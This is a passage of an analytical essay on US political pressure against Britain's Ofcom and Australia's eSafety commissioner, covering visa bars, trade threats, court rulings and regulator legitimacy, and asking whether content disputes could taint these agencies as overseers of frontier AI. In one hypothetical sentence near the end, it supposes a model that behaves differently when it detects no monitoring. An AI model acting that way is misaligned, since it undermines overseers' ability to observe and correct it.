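Inman Grant rejected the "zealot" label and promised a letter "explaining a few things", according to SBS's *eSafety commissioner hits back at US politician's 'zealot for global takedowns' claim*. The conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2026) says that she declined to testify and gave the committee very little information, and that Jordan pressed her again on 30 December. She had a fair reason to refuse, because an Australian official answers to the Australian Parliament for how she applies Australian law, and an American regulator would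 probably turn down a similar invitation from Canberra. But her duties extend to American companies, and she could have given a fuller written account of how she carries them out with little difficulty.

### Who the visa bars hit

Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the visa policy on 28 May 2025. It applies to foreigners who he decides are responsible for censoring protected expression in the United States. His examples were officials who threaten to arrest people over posts they made while in the United States, and officials who demand that American platforms adopt worldwide moderation rules. The law he relies on lets the secretary of state keep out people whose entry could seriously harm American foreign policy.

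Most of Ofcom's work falls outside those examples, because the Online Safety Act requires companies to protect only users in Britain. eSafety's attempt to have the Wakeley video hidden worldwide would fit the second example well.

On 18 July 2025 Rubio revoked the visas of Alexandre de Moraes, a Brazilian Supreme Court judge who had ordered American platforms to block accounts, and of his allies on the court. He gave the censorship of speech in the United States as a reason. On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans:

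- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had been in charge of the Digital Services Act
- Imran Ahmed, the British head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate
- Clare Melford, the British head of the Global Disinformation Index
- Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon, who run the German group HateAid

None of the five was a serving regulator or worked for Ofcom or eSafety. Breton had left the European Commission more than a year earlier. The other four run campaign groups that publish research, lobby governments and advertisers, or help people report abuse. They could ask a platform to remove a post but had no power to order it. Ahmed, a US permanent resident, sued. Within two days a federal judge had temporarily stopped the government from arresting or deporting him.

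The December bars therefore punished people mostly for advocacy, which the First Amendment protects when Americans do it. They were also a warning to Ofcom, because Rubio said he was ready to lengthen the list and had already acted against a serving official, Moraes. A British regulator who can't travel to California would find it harder to deal with the companies there. The bars are a weaker threat to Inman Grant, who is also an American citizen, according to MRC Free Speech America. The government cannot use a visa rule to keep a citizen out, though it could use one against her staff or successor.

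### The FTC's letter to the companies

The FTC enforces American consumer protection law. On 21 August 2025 its chair, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 13 companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and X. He warned them that they might break American law if they censored Americans or weakened Americans' privacy to meet a foreign government's demands, and he named the Online Safety Act as one source of those demands.

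His legal basis is section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. If a messaging company promises that nobody else can read its users' messages, then weakens its encryption everywhere because one government asked, an American user could fairly say the company had deceived her. It is much less certain that a company acts unfairly when it applies a British moderation rule to American users and tells them so, since a private platform may generally choose its own rules.

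A company can comply with both Ferguson's letter and Ofcom, even though the letter sounds like a direct challenge to the regulator. Ferguson objected to companies applying foreign rules to Americans, which British law does not require them to do. A company that runs a separate version of its service for Britain would have little to fear from him. The letter does make it riskier for a company to save money by applying the strictest country's rules to everybody.

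### Sarah Rogers and the British trade talks

Sarah Rogers, the under secretary of state for public diplomacy, has repeatedly criticised Ofcom since she took office in October 2025, mainly for applying British law to Americans speaking on American sites. In January 2026 Ofcom opened its investigation into X over sexualised images that users had made with Grok. British ministers said they would support Ofcom if it sought to block the site. Rogers then told the broadcaster GB News that the United States would not rule out any response if Britain banned X.

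Rogers's objection to blocking X had some merit, because a block would cut millions of British people off from lawful political argument, most of it unrelated to Grok. But the investigation concerned fake sexual images of real people, some of them children, which are a poor example of the political speech she wanted to defend.

Her statement did not say what the response would be, but trade measures are the obvious possibility. In a February 2025 memorandum, Trump had already asked trade officials to examine British and EU rules that lead American companies to moderate content. Under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the US Trade Representative can impose tariffs on a country whose policies unreasonably burden American commerce.

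Trade and British online safety law are linked, but only loosely. The trade deal the two countries announced in May 2025 left the Online Safety Act unchanged, and British ministers said the Act was not up for negotiation. In September 2025 the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement on AI, quantum computing and nuclear power. The US paused it in December. Press reports mentioned American frustration over food standards and Britain's tax on digital services, and some also mentioned online safety rules, so it is hard to say how much Ofcom had to do with the pause. The agreement also provided for the two governments' AI testing institutes to work together, so a dispute that was partly about social media could have slowed cooperation on AI safety.

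Two US tariff measures in 2026 concerned issues other than online safety law. In June Trump threatened 100% tariffs on countries that tax digital services, according to Associated Press' *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that impose digital services tax* (2026). In July he raised tariffs on Australia and other countries, which the Australian trade minister called "completely unjustified". Associated Press' *US tariff hikes linked to claims of foreign forced labor* (2026) reports that the stated reason was forced labour. Even so, a government that has just faced a tariff over one dispute will take a threat over another more seriously.

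### The Digital Duty of Care dispute

In Australia, US officials had a chance to object before a law passed. The government published its draft Digital Duty of Care bill on 8 September 2026. The bill would require online services to find and reduce foreseeable risks of serious harm, and to keep under-18s away from pornography, misogynistic content and posts that encourage eating disorders. Social media platforms would also have to let users switch off the algorithm that picks their posts and see only accounts they follow. Low-risk services would be exempt, such as a café's website, an example given by the communications minister, Anika Wells.

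The most disputed clause in the draft let the minister add new kinds of material or conduct that she was satisfied might cause serious harm. *Who Gets to Define Harm?* (Klein and Klein, 2026) lists three limits that Wells named on this power: she would have to consult eSafety, any member of parliament could move to cancel her decision, and parliament would then vote on it. She argued that the power would have let her act quickly when Grok began producing fake nudes of children. But these limits restrain the minister only if parliament is willing to overrule her. A government with a friendly majority could use the clause to define harm in its own favour.

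White House spokesman Kush Desai responded within a day, telling an Australian outlet that Trump had warned trading partners against "digital services taxes, fines, and other forms of extortion" (Stan, *White House warns Australia over social media algorithm rules carrying A$109M fines*, 2026). Wells said she had heard nothing directly from Washington. In a television interview transcript published by the Minister for Communications, the presenter suggested that Canada had learnt about Trump's anger "the hard way". Canada had dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

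The US Embassy made a fuller case on 22 September in a submission to the government's consultation. According to AAP's *‘Censorship’: US urges overhaul to social media laws* (2026), it made these points:

- Vague definitions of harm could become a tool for "viewpoint-based censorship", because platforms would remove too much to avoid fines.
- Making a platform filter content is no different from making it remove content.
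- Most of the affected platforms are American and serve American users too, so Australia should exempt them.

The worry about over-removal is reasonable. Companies restricted harmless material when similar British duties began in 2025, and wider definitions give them more reason to do so. The embassy's comparison of filtering with removal also has some merit, because a post that no feed shows has few readers. But the comparison applies much better to the bill's child protection rules than to the choice of feed, because the government hides nothing from a user who chooses to see only the accounts she follows.

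An American lawyer could still object to that choice on the platform's behalf. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's decisions about which posts to show and how to arrange them, so a rule that makes the platform offer another arrangement arguably interferes with its own speech. This is a serious argument in an American court, but it concerns the platform's freedom rather than the user's.

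The request for an exemption is the hardest to defend. If the law exempted Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Snapchat and X, it would cover TikTok and little else that Australian teenagers use. The exemption would also leave TikTok's users exposed to whatever censorship the embassy feared.

Google, Meta, TikTok and Snap warned a Senate inquiry in November that fear of liability could lead to widespread censorship, and a Google executive said the rule on age checks might force the company to block under-18s from Gmail. Inman Grant replied that she had seen no sign in the past two years that companies were removing too much content (Stan, 2026, *Australia’s online safety chief rejects censorship fears over new bill*). She said that companies try to show users as much as possible and that most excessive removals come from automated moderation without human checks.

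Her answer is not very reassuring. The year before, Ofcom had worried about over-moderation in Britain under a law much like the one Australia was considering. Automated moderation isn't really a separate cause either, because a company with millions of posts to check and a large fine to avoid will rely on software. She was more persuasive when she accepted that a narrower definition of harmful content would help her office enforce the law. The companies had an obvious financial interest in predicting the worst.

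The lower house had passed the bill in October with 23 amendments. The opposition Coalition opposed it, so the government needed the Greens' support in the Senate and made a deal with them on 24 November. That day, the US ambassador, David Brat, objected that fines of up to 5% of global revenue would "push platforms to censor lawful speech".

Parliament passed the bill the next day. The Senate approved it by 36 votes to 23, and the House of Representatives accepted the Senate's changes by 97 to 43, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). Some reports from that week, such as AAP's *Social media overhaul poised to pass as deal reached* (2026), describe the bill as about to pass because they appeared between the deal and the votes. The duty takes effect a year after the vote, according to Stan's *Australia passes online safety law letting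 users sue big tech* (2026).

The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the law "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* (2026) had been more moderate in September, accepting that big technology companies should answer for harm to children but objecting to the minister's powers and to weak protection for journalism. Australian politicians are therefore making the censorship charge as well as American officials, and Australian voters may decide whether the law survives.

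### What US officials want

Klein and Klein see the embassy's intervention as part of a worldwide campaign to protect American technology companies. The exemption request is good evidence for this, because a principled objection to vague speech rules would apply to a Chinese-owned platform as much as to an American one. The White House also grouped fines for breaking a safety law with digital services taxes, which have nothing to do with speech. In Britain, the embassy told the government's consultation on children's safety that a ban on under-16s would place "disproportionate" costs on American companies, according to Net Influencer (2026).

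The companies have asked for this help. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he would work with Trump to resist foreign governments that went after American companies and pushed for more censorship.

Commercial interest only partly explains the pressure. Rogers and members of Congress also took up the argument about the treatment of 4chan and Kiwi Farms, which matter very little to the American economy. American law restricts government control of speech unusually tightly, and many Americans who dislike Trump would consider the Australian adult-abuse power unconstitutional. Civil liberties groups with no stake in Meta's profits, such as the EFF, make the same complaint about over-removal.

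Domestic politics is another reason for the pressure. Republicans had complained for years that the Biden administration pressed platforms to remove conservative posts, and Jordan's committee had investigated the claim. A foreign regulator is a convenient new target for that complaint, especially one who once worked for American technology companies. Jordan also risks little by criticizing Ofcom and eSafety, because the people they serve don't vote in Ohio.

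These motives probably coexist, even within one document, and they don't determine whether the objection is right. An Australian who thinks the embassy was lobbying for Meta can still share its worry about the minister's power to define harm. Klein and Klein, who are deeply suspicious of Washington, do share it. They fear that a government could use that power against people who campaign for the Palestinians.

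### The charge of inconsistency

Critics can point to American laws that resemble the ones US officials condemn. On 19 May 2025, nine days before Rubio announced the visa policy, Trump signed the Take It Down Act. The Act, which the FTC enforces, makes platforms remove intimate images within 48 hours when the person in them complains that she didn't consent. American free-speech groups objected that false complaints could lead platforms to delete lawful pictures, the same argument the embassy later made in Canberra.

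American states go further. Texas requires age checks on pornography sites, and California restricts algorithmic feeds for children. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of the Californian law. In March 2026 a California jury found against Meta and YouTube over product designs that were dangerous for young people, and Meta later agreed to pay US$18 billion to settle claims by several states, as Information Age reports. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about US$200 billion, so Australia's maximum fine of 5% of revenue would be roughly US$10 billion. The settlement covers years of conduct and many plaintiffs, but it makes it hard to call a large Australian fine extortion just because of its size.

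Congress is also still arguing about children's accounts. A week before the White House attacked the Australian draft, a House subcommittee advanced a Republican bill on children and social media after replacing a proposed ban with a requirement for consent to data use, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids' social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026). This fits the embassy's advice to Britain to rely on parents rather than bans, so US officials were fairly consistent on this point.

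US officials have a worse record on informal pressure than the regulators they accuse of censorship. In September 2025 Brendan Carr, who chairs the agency that licenses American broadcasters, threatened action over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. The network ABC took Kimmel's show off the air within hours and restored it about a week later. In October 2025 the Justice Department demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app that people used to report sightings of immigration officers, and Apple did so. An Australian official who asked X to hide Celine Baumgarten's video applied similar pressure but had less power to back up the request.

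The administration has also used immigration law against people for what they have said. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign students and academics for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech.

Americans can reasonably reply that the Take It Down Act covers a narrow kind of material with little value as public debate, while the Australian bill uses much broader terms such as "serious harm". American judges can also strike down speech laws under the Constitution, as they have done with several state laws on children and social media, whereas Australian judges can rely only on the implied freedom of political communication. Americans can also argue that one country's own failures do not make another country's censorship acceptable.

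This reply works fairly well for the laws, because American rules on intimate images and pornography are easier to justify than a power to add new harms by ministerial decision. It doesn't work for Kimmel or ICEBlock, where officials with power over a company pressed it to drop lawful expression. Broadcasters use public airwaves and arguably owe the public something in return, but a licence condition doesn't justify punishing a joke, and Apple doesn't use the airwaves at all. US officials can therefore make a sound objection to a foreign law even though their own conduct makes them less credible in raising it.

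### What the pressure has changed

Neither regulator appears to have reversed a decision because of American pressure. Ofcom imposed most of its fines on 4chan in March 2026, ten months after Rubio announced the visa policy, and was still investigating X that month despite Rogers's warning. The British government promised in February 2026 to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act. In June it announced limits on under-16s, the same month the embassy objected to them.

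Australia moved even further from what Washington wanted. The Nightly's *Anthony Albanese won’t be deterred from UN tech policy pitch* reported in September that the prime minister would go ahead regardless. Parliament then refused the exemption, kept the choice of feed, gave users a right to sue and raised the maximum fine. But it tightened the definition of content that promotes hatred of women. Wells said the definition covered material pushing violence and harassment at children, not opinions about feminism. The change answers part of the complaint about vagueness, but Australian groups, the opposition and the companies had made the same complaint, and Inman Grant herself had been open to narrower wording.

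Australian courts have changed eSafety's behaviour more than Congress has, through the Wakeley and Baumgarten cases. Both cases concerned practices that American critics also object to, but X's lawyers and an Australian user forced the changes.

US pressure has worked better in other technology disputes. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said that Britain had dropped a secret order requiring Apple to give it access to users' encrypted data worldwide. The *Financial Times* later reported that Britain had issued a new order limited to British users. That dispute arose under surveillance law and did not involve Ofcom. Britain seems to have dropped its demand for foreign users' data but kept it for British users, and the Online Safety Act already has a similar focus on British users. Canada dropped its digital services tax entirely, but it did so during trade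 talks, and the tax mattered mainly for revenue. British ministers would find it more embarrassing to give up a law that they had presented as protection for children.

Some effects would be hard to see from outside. Ofcom might choose to investigate a small pornography site instead of a large American network and never record that US pressure influenced the choice. A minister might delay a bill until a round of trade talks ended. Companies could also become more willing to resist, though so far only a handful of American sites seem to have openly refused Ofcom's demands.

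## What legitimacy means for a regulator, and how it can be lost

A regulator's legitimacy can mean that it has the authority to act or that people accept that authority. A judge who upholds one of Ofcom's orders decides that Ofcom had the authority to act. An American official who calls Ofcom a censor doesn't necessarily contradict that ruling, but the official's hostility is evidence that some people don't accept Ofcom's authority, and they may go on rejecting it whatever the judge decides.

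### Having the right to rule, and seeming to have it

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane drew this distinction in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). In their account, an institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing violations. It has sociological legitimacy if people widely believe it has that right. The first can be called justified legitimacy, meaning the institution has a good claim to exercise authority, judged by law and principle. The second can be called perceived legitimacy, meaning a particular audience accepts the institution as a rightful authority.

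An agency can have legal authority or public approval without having both. If an eSafety officer gets X to hide a video that most Australians find repellent, the public may approve even if the law gave her no power to demand it. People can also hate a regulator that follows its statute exactly.

Buchanan and Keohane had bodies like the World Trade Organization in mind, but several of their tests for justified legitimacy also apply to a national regulator. An institution should respect basic human rights, follow its own procedures and stated goals, and do about as much good as any feasible alternative. They deliberately require less than perfect justice, because people who disagree about what is just still need institutions they can all support. So Ofcom wouldn't lose its claim to authority over one clumsy code. eSafety's handling of Celine Baumgarten's video is more serious, because staff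 used an informal message to get a removal that Parliament had not authorised them to order.

The test about alternatives matters most for AI. An agency with a flawed record could still be a better choice than one with a clean record if it had better engineers.

In *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), the sociologist Mark Suchman defined legitimacy as a general belief that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by a society's norms. People may hold that belief because the organisation serves their interests, because they think it does the right thing, or because they take it for granted. Ofcom's management of the airwaves is taken for granted, and hardly anyone questions its right to stop a pirate radio station from interfering with air traffic control. Its online safety work is too new for that, so Ofcom still has to persuade people that the work is legitimate. Suchman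 also thought that, because the belief is general, it could survive isolated lapses but that a run of them would erode it.

Scholars of the European Union distinguish three kinds of legitimacy, which helps identify where an institution's legitimacy is weak. Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), separated input legitimacy, which comes from giving people a say in decisions, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on the process between the two, such as whether officials work openly and listen to the people they affect. Schmidt argued that a good process cannot make up for poor results or missing representation, but a bad process can discredit both the results and the representation.

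American users of 4chan have no say in British law, so Ofcom's input legitimacy with them is weak however well it does its job. Its output legitimacy is weak with British child safety campaigners, because they see few results. Its process is fairly good, since it consults at length and publishes its reasoning, but outsiders can't see all of it. In January 2025 David Babbs of the campaign group Clean Up the Internet asked Ofcom for information about its meetings with Meta and other large companies, and Ofcom refused. The tribunal's decision in *David Babbs v The Information Commissioner & Anor* records the group's fear that the companies had influenced the codes on illegal content with arguments nobody else had been able to challenge. *UK's Ofcom wins legal challenge over secrecy surrounding meetings with Big Tech* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that a judge backed Ofcom's interpretation of the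 Communications Act in March 2026. The group said it would appeal.

The secrecy may be lawful, but Ofcom still loses some throughput legitimacy because of it. The request reflects Clean Up the Internet's worry that Ofcom is too close to the American companies, whereas US officials accuse Ofcom of persecuting those companies.

### Audiences that want opposite things

In *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (2008), the legal scholar Julia Black explained why regulators' legitimacy is so often disputed. Different groups judge a regulator by different standards. Some care most about whether it keeps within the law, others about whether it is fair, effective or democratic. Satisfying one group may make the regulator illegitimate to another, so it can't solve the problem just by trying harder.

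Ofcom's broadcasting work faced legal challenges from opposing sides in late 2026. On 5 November, Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) announced that a judge had let the campaign group challenge Ofcom's refusal to investigate the channel TalkTV over programmes about transgender people. The group argues, among other things, that TalkTV broke the rule requiring "due impartiality". A month later, the rival channel GB News lost a case in which it argued that Ofcom had wrongly enforced the same rule against it. Investigating more programmes will anger people who think Ofcom already polices opinion, while investigating fewer will lead to further complaints from Good Law Project.

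In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter describes how agencies gain and lose power through such audiences. He treats reputation as a set of beliefs about what an organisation is distinctively able and obliged to do. His central example is thalidomide. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up approval of the drug because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. It turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries, and the FDA became famous for having kept it off the American market. This reputation for safety helped the agency gain new authority in 1962, when Congress empowered it to demand proof that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

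If a good reputation can spread from one task to another, a bad one presumably can too, though not every part of it has to. In *Reputation and Public Administration* (2012), Carpenter and George Krause distinguish an agency's reputation for getting results, for moral purpose, for fair procedure and for technical skill. Someone could think that Ofcom has excellent engineers but uses them for a bad purpose. Whether she would trust those engineers to test an AI model depends on which belief she applies to the new job.

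### Voters and parliaments

British voters mostly support the rules that Ofcom enforces to protect children. At the end of July 2025, days after the new age checks began, YouGov found that 69% of adults in Great Britain supported the rules requiring age verification on websites that may contain pornography, while 22% opposed them. Only 24% thought the rules would be effective at keeping under-18s away from pornography.

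Australians were at least as favourable to their own government's plan to ban under-16s from social media. YouGov polled 1,515 voters between 15 and 21 November 2024, and 77% supported the ban, up from 61% in August. The poll took place a year before the ban took effect, so respondents had no experience of eSafety enforcing it.

All these questions are about rules, not whether Ofcom or eSafety is entitled to give orders or has used its powers well. Their wording also affects the results. Protecting children from pornography is about the most popular thing an online safety regulator does, and support would probably be lower if people were asked about showing a passport to watch footage from Gaza. The polls are good evidence that most voters don't regard online safety regulation as a whole as censorship, but weak evidence that they trust the agencies.

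Ministers seem to think timidity is the greater danger to that trust. In November 2025 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, warned that Ofcom could lose the public's trust if it did not use its powers. The low expectations in the YouGov poll suggest the same risk, since people who approve of a law but expect it to fail are likely to blame whoever enforces it.

Voters also want somebody to have strong powers over AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024, and 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. The question did not name a regulator, so the result doesn't show confidence in Ofcom, but it suggests that dislike of regulation in general would not be much of an obstacle.

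Parliaments give the agencies most of their input legitimacy. Britain passed the Online Safety Act under a Conservative government in 2023, and the Labour government that followed has kept and extended it. But the agreement between parties is weakening. Reform UK promised in July 2025 to repeal the Act, and the Australian opposition has promised to repeal the new Digital Duty of Care law. The laws remain binding, but a party that wins an election is entitled to change them, and an AI company facing an unpopular demand might wait for the next government.

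### What British judges have decided about Ofcom

Courts are the best check on whether an agency has stayed within its powers, because they hear both sides and give reasons. Their rulings are a weaker guide to whether those powers are wise. An English judge conducting a judicial review decides whether the regulator's decision was lawful and leaves the merits mostly to the regulator.

Ofcom's most important win so far came on 30 October 2026. In February it had sent Meta, TikTok and X notices demanding six kinds of information, including user numbers, content moderation figures and the number of appeals by British users against moderation decisions. The companies jointly challenged the notices in the High Court. According to the Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026), their main argument was that the Act already has a separate system for making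 platforms publish transparency reports. That system covers less information and could not have started before June 2026, so the companies accused Ofcom of using its general power to get round those limits.

The judges agreed with the companies that a public body may not use a general power to escape the safeguards on a more specific one. But they held that Ofcom had not done so, because transparency reports exist to inform the public, while Ofcom wanted this material for its own work and might not be allowed to publish it. They thought the companies' argument was too weak to deserve a full hearing.

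TikTok also argued that Ofcom had made up its mind in advance. It said Ofcom had wanted an in-house database since late 2024 and then worked backwards to find a legal reason for collecting the data. The court accepted that Ofcom may well have been keen to have the information. But the law lets officials lean towards a decision as long as they remain open to changing their minds, and Ofcom had consulted the companies before sending the final notices.

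*Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that X called Ofcom's notice "the most burdensome information request X has received from any regulator" and said it would cost millions of pounds. The court rejected the claim that the demands were disproportionate. *Meta and Tiktok lose High Court battle against Ofcom's regulatory data demands* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) calls the case the first judicial review to test Ofcom's new powers. The ruling is strong evidence that Ofcom is allowed to collect detailed data from large companies even when they object to the cost and suspect its motives, but it isn't evidence of whether Ofcom will use the data well.

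Meta has a better chance in its other case, which challenges how Ofcom calculates its fees and maximum fines. Ofcom bases both on a company's worldwide revenue from the kinds of service the Act covers, and Meta wants it to count only British revenue. If a company earned £100 billion from such services, £5 billion of it in Britain, Ofcom's formula would allow a fine of up to £10 billion, while one based on British revenue would allow up to £500 million.

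Meta's lawyer said Ofcom's approach could leave companies like Meta "bearing the vast majority of Ofcom's costs" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta challenges Ofcom's online safety fine maths in UK court*). Meta also disputes how Ofcom calculates a penalty when several services under one owner share liability. Ofcom answered that the formula sets a ceiling and doesn't determine the actual fine. The children's rights group 5Rights intervened on Ofcom's side, arguing that Parliament wanted a strong deterrent.

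In March 2026 a judge found this claim arguable and gave Meta permission to bring it. The High Court moved the hearing forward from November to October (*Meta Platforms Inc -v- Ofcom*, 2026), but the judges had not ruled by the end of October. Alexandros Antoniou, a media law lecturer whom Stanciuc quotes, thinks Meta's broadest argument will be hard to sustain. If Meta wins, Ofcom will also have to redo its calculations for other large platforms, according to The Next Web's *Meta takes Ofcom to the High Court*. Losing would show that Ofcom had misjudged the limits of its own power, which would be embarrassing and would confirm one of Meta's complaints, but it would have no bearing on whether Ofcom censors anyone.

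The GB News case is closer to the censorship charge because it concerned what a channel broadcast. In February 2024 GB News showed a live programme in which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, answered questions from an audience. Ofcom decided the programme gave him a "mostly uncontested platform" in the run-up to an election, and fined the channel £100,000. GB News said it had planned similar programmes with other party leaders, but that Labour put its appearance on hold once Ofcom announced an investigation.

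Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled against GB News on 4 December 2026. She said the channel should have made other arrangements to stay impartial, but "There was no plan B" (RadioToday, *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine*, 2026). She dismissed the challenge to Ofcom's finding and refused permission to challenge the fine, according to *Anya Proops KC, Christopher Knight KC, David Glen and Raphael Hogarth* (Crane, 2026), a notice from a barristers' chambers that had lawyers on both sides. GB News is considering an appeal.

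The channel's complaint has some force on grounds of fairness, since Ofcom's investigation seems to have made the planned balance harder to achieve. The same judge has ruled against Ofcom before. In February 2025 she quashed its findings about two GB News programmes that Jacob Rees-Mogg presented while he was a Conservative MP, because Ofcom had applied rules for news programmes to a current affairs show. So British courts do sometimes stop Ofcom when it goes too far.

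These broadcasting rules are an older and stricter content mandate than the Online Safety Act, which does not require websites to be impartial. But an American who reads that Ofcom fined a channel over an interview with a politician may not care which statute it used, and the story could still harm Ofcom's reputation as an online regulator.

In August 2025 Mr Justice Johnson dismissed a challenge by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, to the ministerial rules that decide which services face the Online Safety Act's heaviest duties. But he accepted that Wikipedia contributes a great deal to free expression, and he raised the possibility that imposing those duties on it could breach Article 10, according to LexisNexis' *High Court rejects Wikimedia's pre-emptive challenge to OSA 2023 Category 1 thresholds* (2025). Ofcom's claim to authority over Wikipedia therefore depends partly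 on decisions still to come.

### The mixed record in Australia

eSafety has done worse than Ofcom in court. It won the case about its child abuse reporting notice to Twitter, including X's appeal. It lost over Chris Elston's post and over the alert about Baumgarten's video, and it failed to keep the worldwide order against the Wakeley footage.

The win concerned a demand for information, and the three defeats concerned particular posts. Four cases can't establish a rule, and eSafety issues plenty of notices that nobody challenges. But the difference makes sense, because a demand that a company describe its own systems puts little direct burden on speech, and a judge can check it against a fairly clear statutory power. An order about one person's words requires an official to judge intention, harm and political context, often within a day. Much of frontier AI oversight would consist of demands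 for information, so the agencies' record on those demands is more relevant than their record on individual posts.

### X objects, sues and reports every quarter

Large companies show what they accept by what they do as well as by what they say. X has called the British Act a threat to free speech, and in January 2026, during the row over Grok, Elon Musk said the British government wanted "any excuse for censorship". In May X made a set of public commitments to Ofcom on illegal hate and terrorist material. Ofcom (2026) lists the details:

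- X will review posts that British users report through its illegal-content tool within 24 hours on average, measured over three months.
- It will review at least 85% of them within 48 hours.
- It will block British access to accounts reported for illegal terrorist content if it finds that a banned terrorist organisation runs them.
- It will send Ofcom performance figures every quarter for a year.

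X met the speed targets in its first report, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), but Ofcom still doubted how well X was removing illegal posts. X supplies the figures itself, and the targets measure how quickly it reviews reported posts, not whether it makes the right decision. X could therefore meet both targets while leaving every illegal post up or taking down many lawful ones.

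Still, X made these promises while it was suing Ofcom over the February data demands. It also changed its age checks after Ofcom found that some unverified users could still reach pornography. One would expect roughly this from a company that dislikes a regulator but accepts that it has authority. Such a company argues in public, goes to court when a demand seems excessive, and otherwise mostly complies.

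Obedience of this kind doesn't prove that X thinks Ofcom is legitimate. X may fear a fine of 10% of its revenue, or the loss of its British users. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler tried to separate fear from acceptance. He interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and 804 of them again a year later. Those who regarded the police and courts as legitimate were more likely to say that they obeyed everyday laws, while fear of punishment made much less difference. The participants were reporting their own behaviour, and a company with a compliance department is quite different from an individual. But the distinction still matters, because somebody who obeys out of fear has no reason to do more than the rules require.

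In Suchman's terms, Ofcom has at best pragmatic acceptance from the big platforms. Meta said it was "disappointed" by the October ruling and that the demands went beyond what was necessary, but it has also said it is committed to cooperating with Ofcom. 4chan, by contrast, denies that Ofcom has any authority over it and has not paid its fines.

Ofcom and eSafety don't regulate US officials or answer to them, but those officials can make the agencies' work harder through visas, trade talks and pressure on companies. Many of them reject the agencies' claims on principle, so better procedures or results would not win them over. Granting the exemption for American platforms that the US Embassy in Canberra requested might win them over, but eSafety would then lose its standing with Australian parents. This is the hardest form of Black's dilemma, because British and Australian voters have a better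 claim to be heard than US officials do.

### When dislike becomes political taint

Unpopularity alone doesn't make an agency unfit for a new task. Tax collectors are unpopular everywhere and still collect taxes. Political taint is narrower. It is a loss of perceived legitimacy, earned in one task, that makes an agency less able to do another. For an online safety regulator that takes on frontier AI, it requires three things:

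1. An audience rejects the agency's content work.
2. That audience extends its rejection to the agency's AI work.
3. It then withdraws something that an AI overseer needs, such as access to models, help with enforcement or political support.

All three conditions have to hold for the same audience. 4chan rejects Ofcom's content work and refuses to cooperate, but it doesn't build frontier models, so an AI overseer would lose nothing without its cooperation. A free-speech group might distrust Ofcom on AI as well, but it has no model to withhold from an overseer. Its opinion would matter only if it persuaded a company, a party or a government to act.

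The audiences differ a great deal in what they can withhold, and in how easily an agency could manage without it.

| Audience | What it could withhold | What the agency could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Voters and opposition parties | The overseer's powers and budget, after an election | Very little, beyond earning support from more than one party |
| Courts | Orders against a company that refuses to comply | Keep within the statute, or ask Parliament to change it |
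| AI companies | Early access to models, technical help and candid warnings | Use legal penalties, but only for what the law requires |
| US officials | Joint testing, shared intelligence and travel to the United States | Very little, beyond relying on its own government's diplomacy |

It also matters why someone opposes a regulator or refuses to cooperate with it. Suppose an American company refuses to let Ofcom examine an unreleased model because it fears leaks, and would refuse any other foreign agency for the same reason. Ofcom lacks access it needs, but its content work is not the reason. The content work would be the cause only if the company would have given access to a British agency with no history of policing speech. Similarly, a US official who opposes every foreign rule on American technology would still object if a different agency had the job.

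X is a good test of the definition because Musk's companies also build Grok. X's public attacks on the British Act meet the first condition. They may or may not meet the second, since X could regard a safety test of Grok as more censorship or as an ordinary technical inspection. On present evidence, X does not meet the third, because it sends Ofcom its quarterly figures and has fought the data demands through the courts. An agency that companies dislike but obey is not tainted. Counting it as tainted would let any regulated company veto its regulator by complaining loudly enough.

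That result holds only for things the law can compel. If a statute required developers to hand over models for testing and set a large enough penalty, X would probably hand over Grok, whatever Musk thought of Ofcom. But an overseer also needs information that is hard to specify in a legal notice. Engineers may notice that a model behaves strangely when it detects no sign of monitoring, weeks before anyone could say whether the law requires a report. They might tell an overseer they trust the same day, but wait for legal advice if they see it as a censor. An agency that companies merely obey would miss that early warning, so the more an oversight system relies on voluntary help, the less dislike it takes to produce taint.

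## Whether the censorship charge carries over to AI models

Political taint can arise only if people who reject an agency's work on posts extend that rejection to its work on AI. The argument that they will do so has four steps:

1. Ofcom and eSafety police speech.
2. AI models produce speech.
3. An agency that polices speech will use its powers over AI to shape what models say.
4. American companies and officials will therefore refuse to accept it as an overseer of frontier AI.

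### From posts to models

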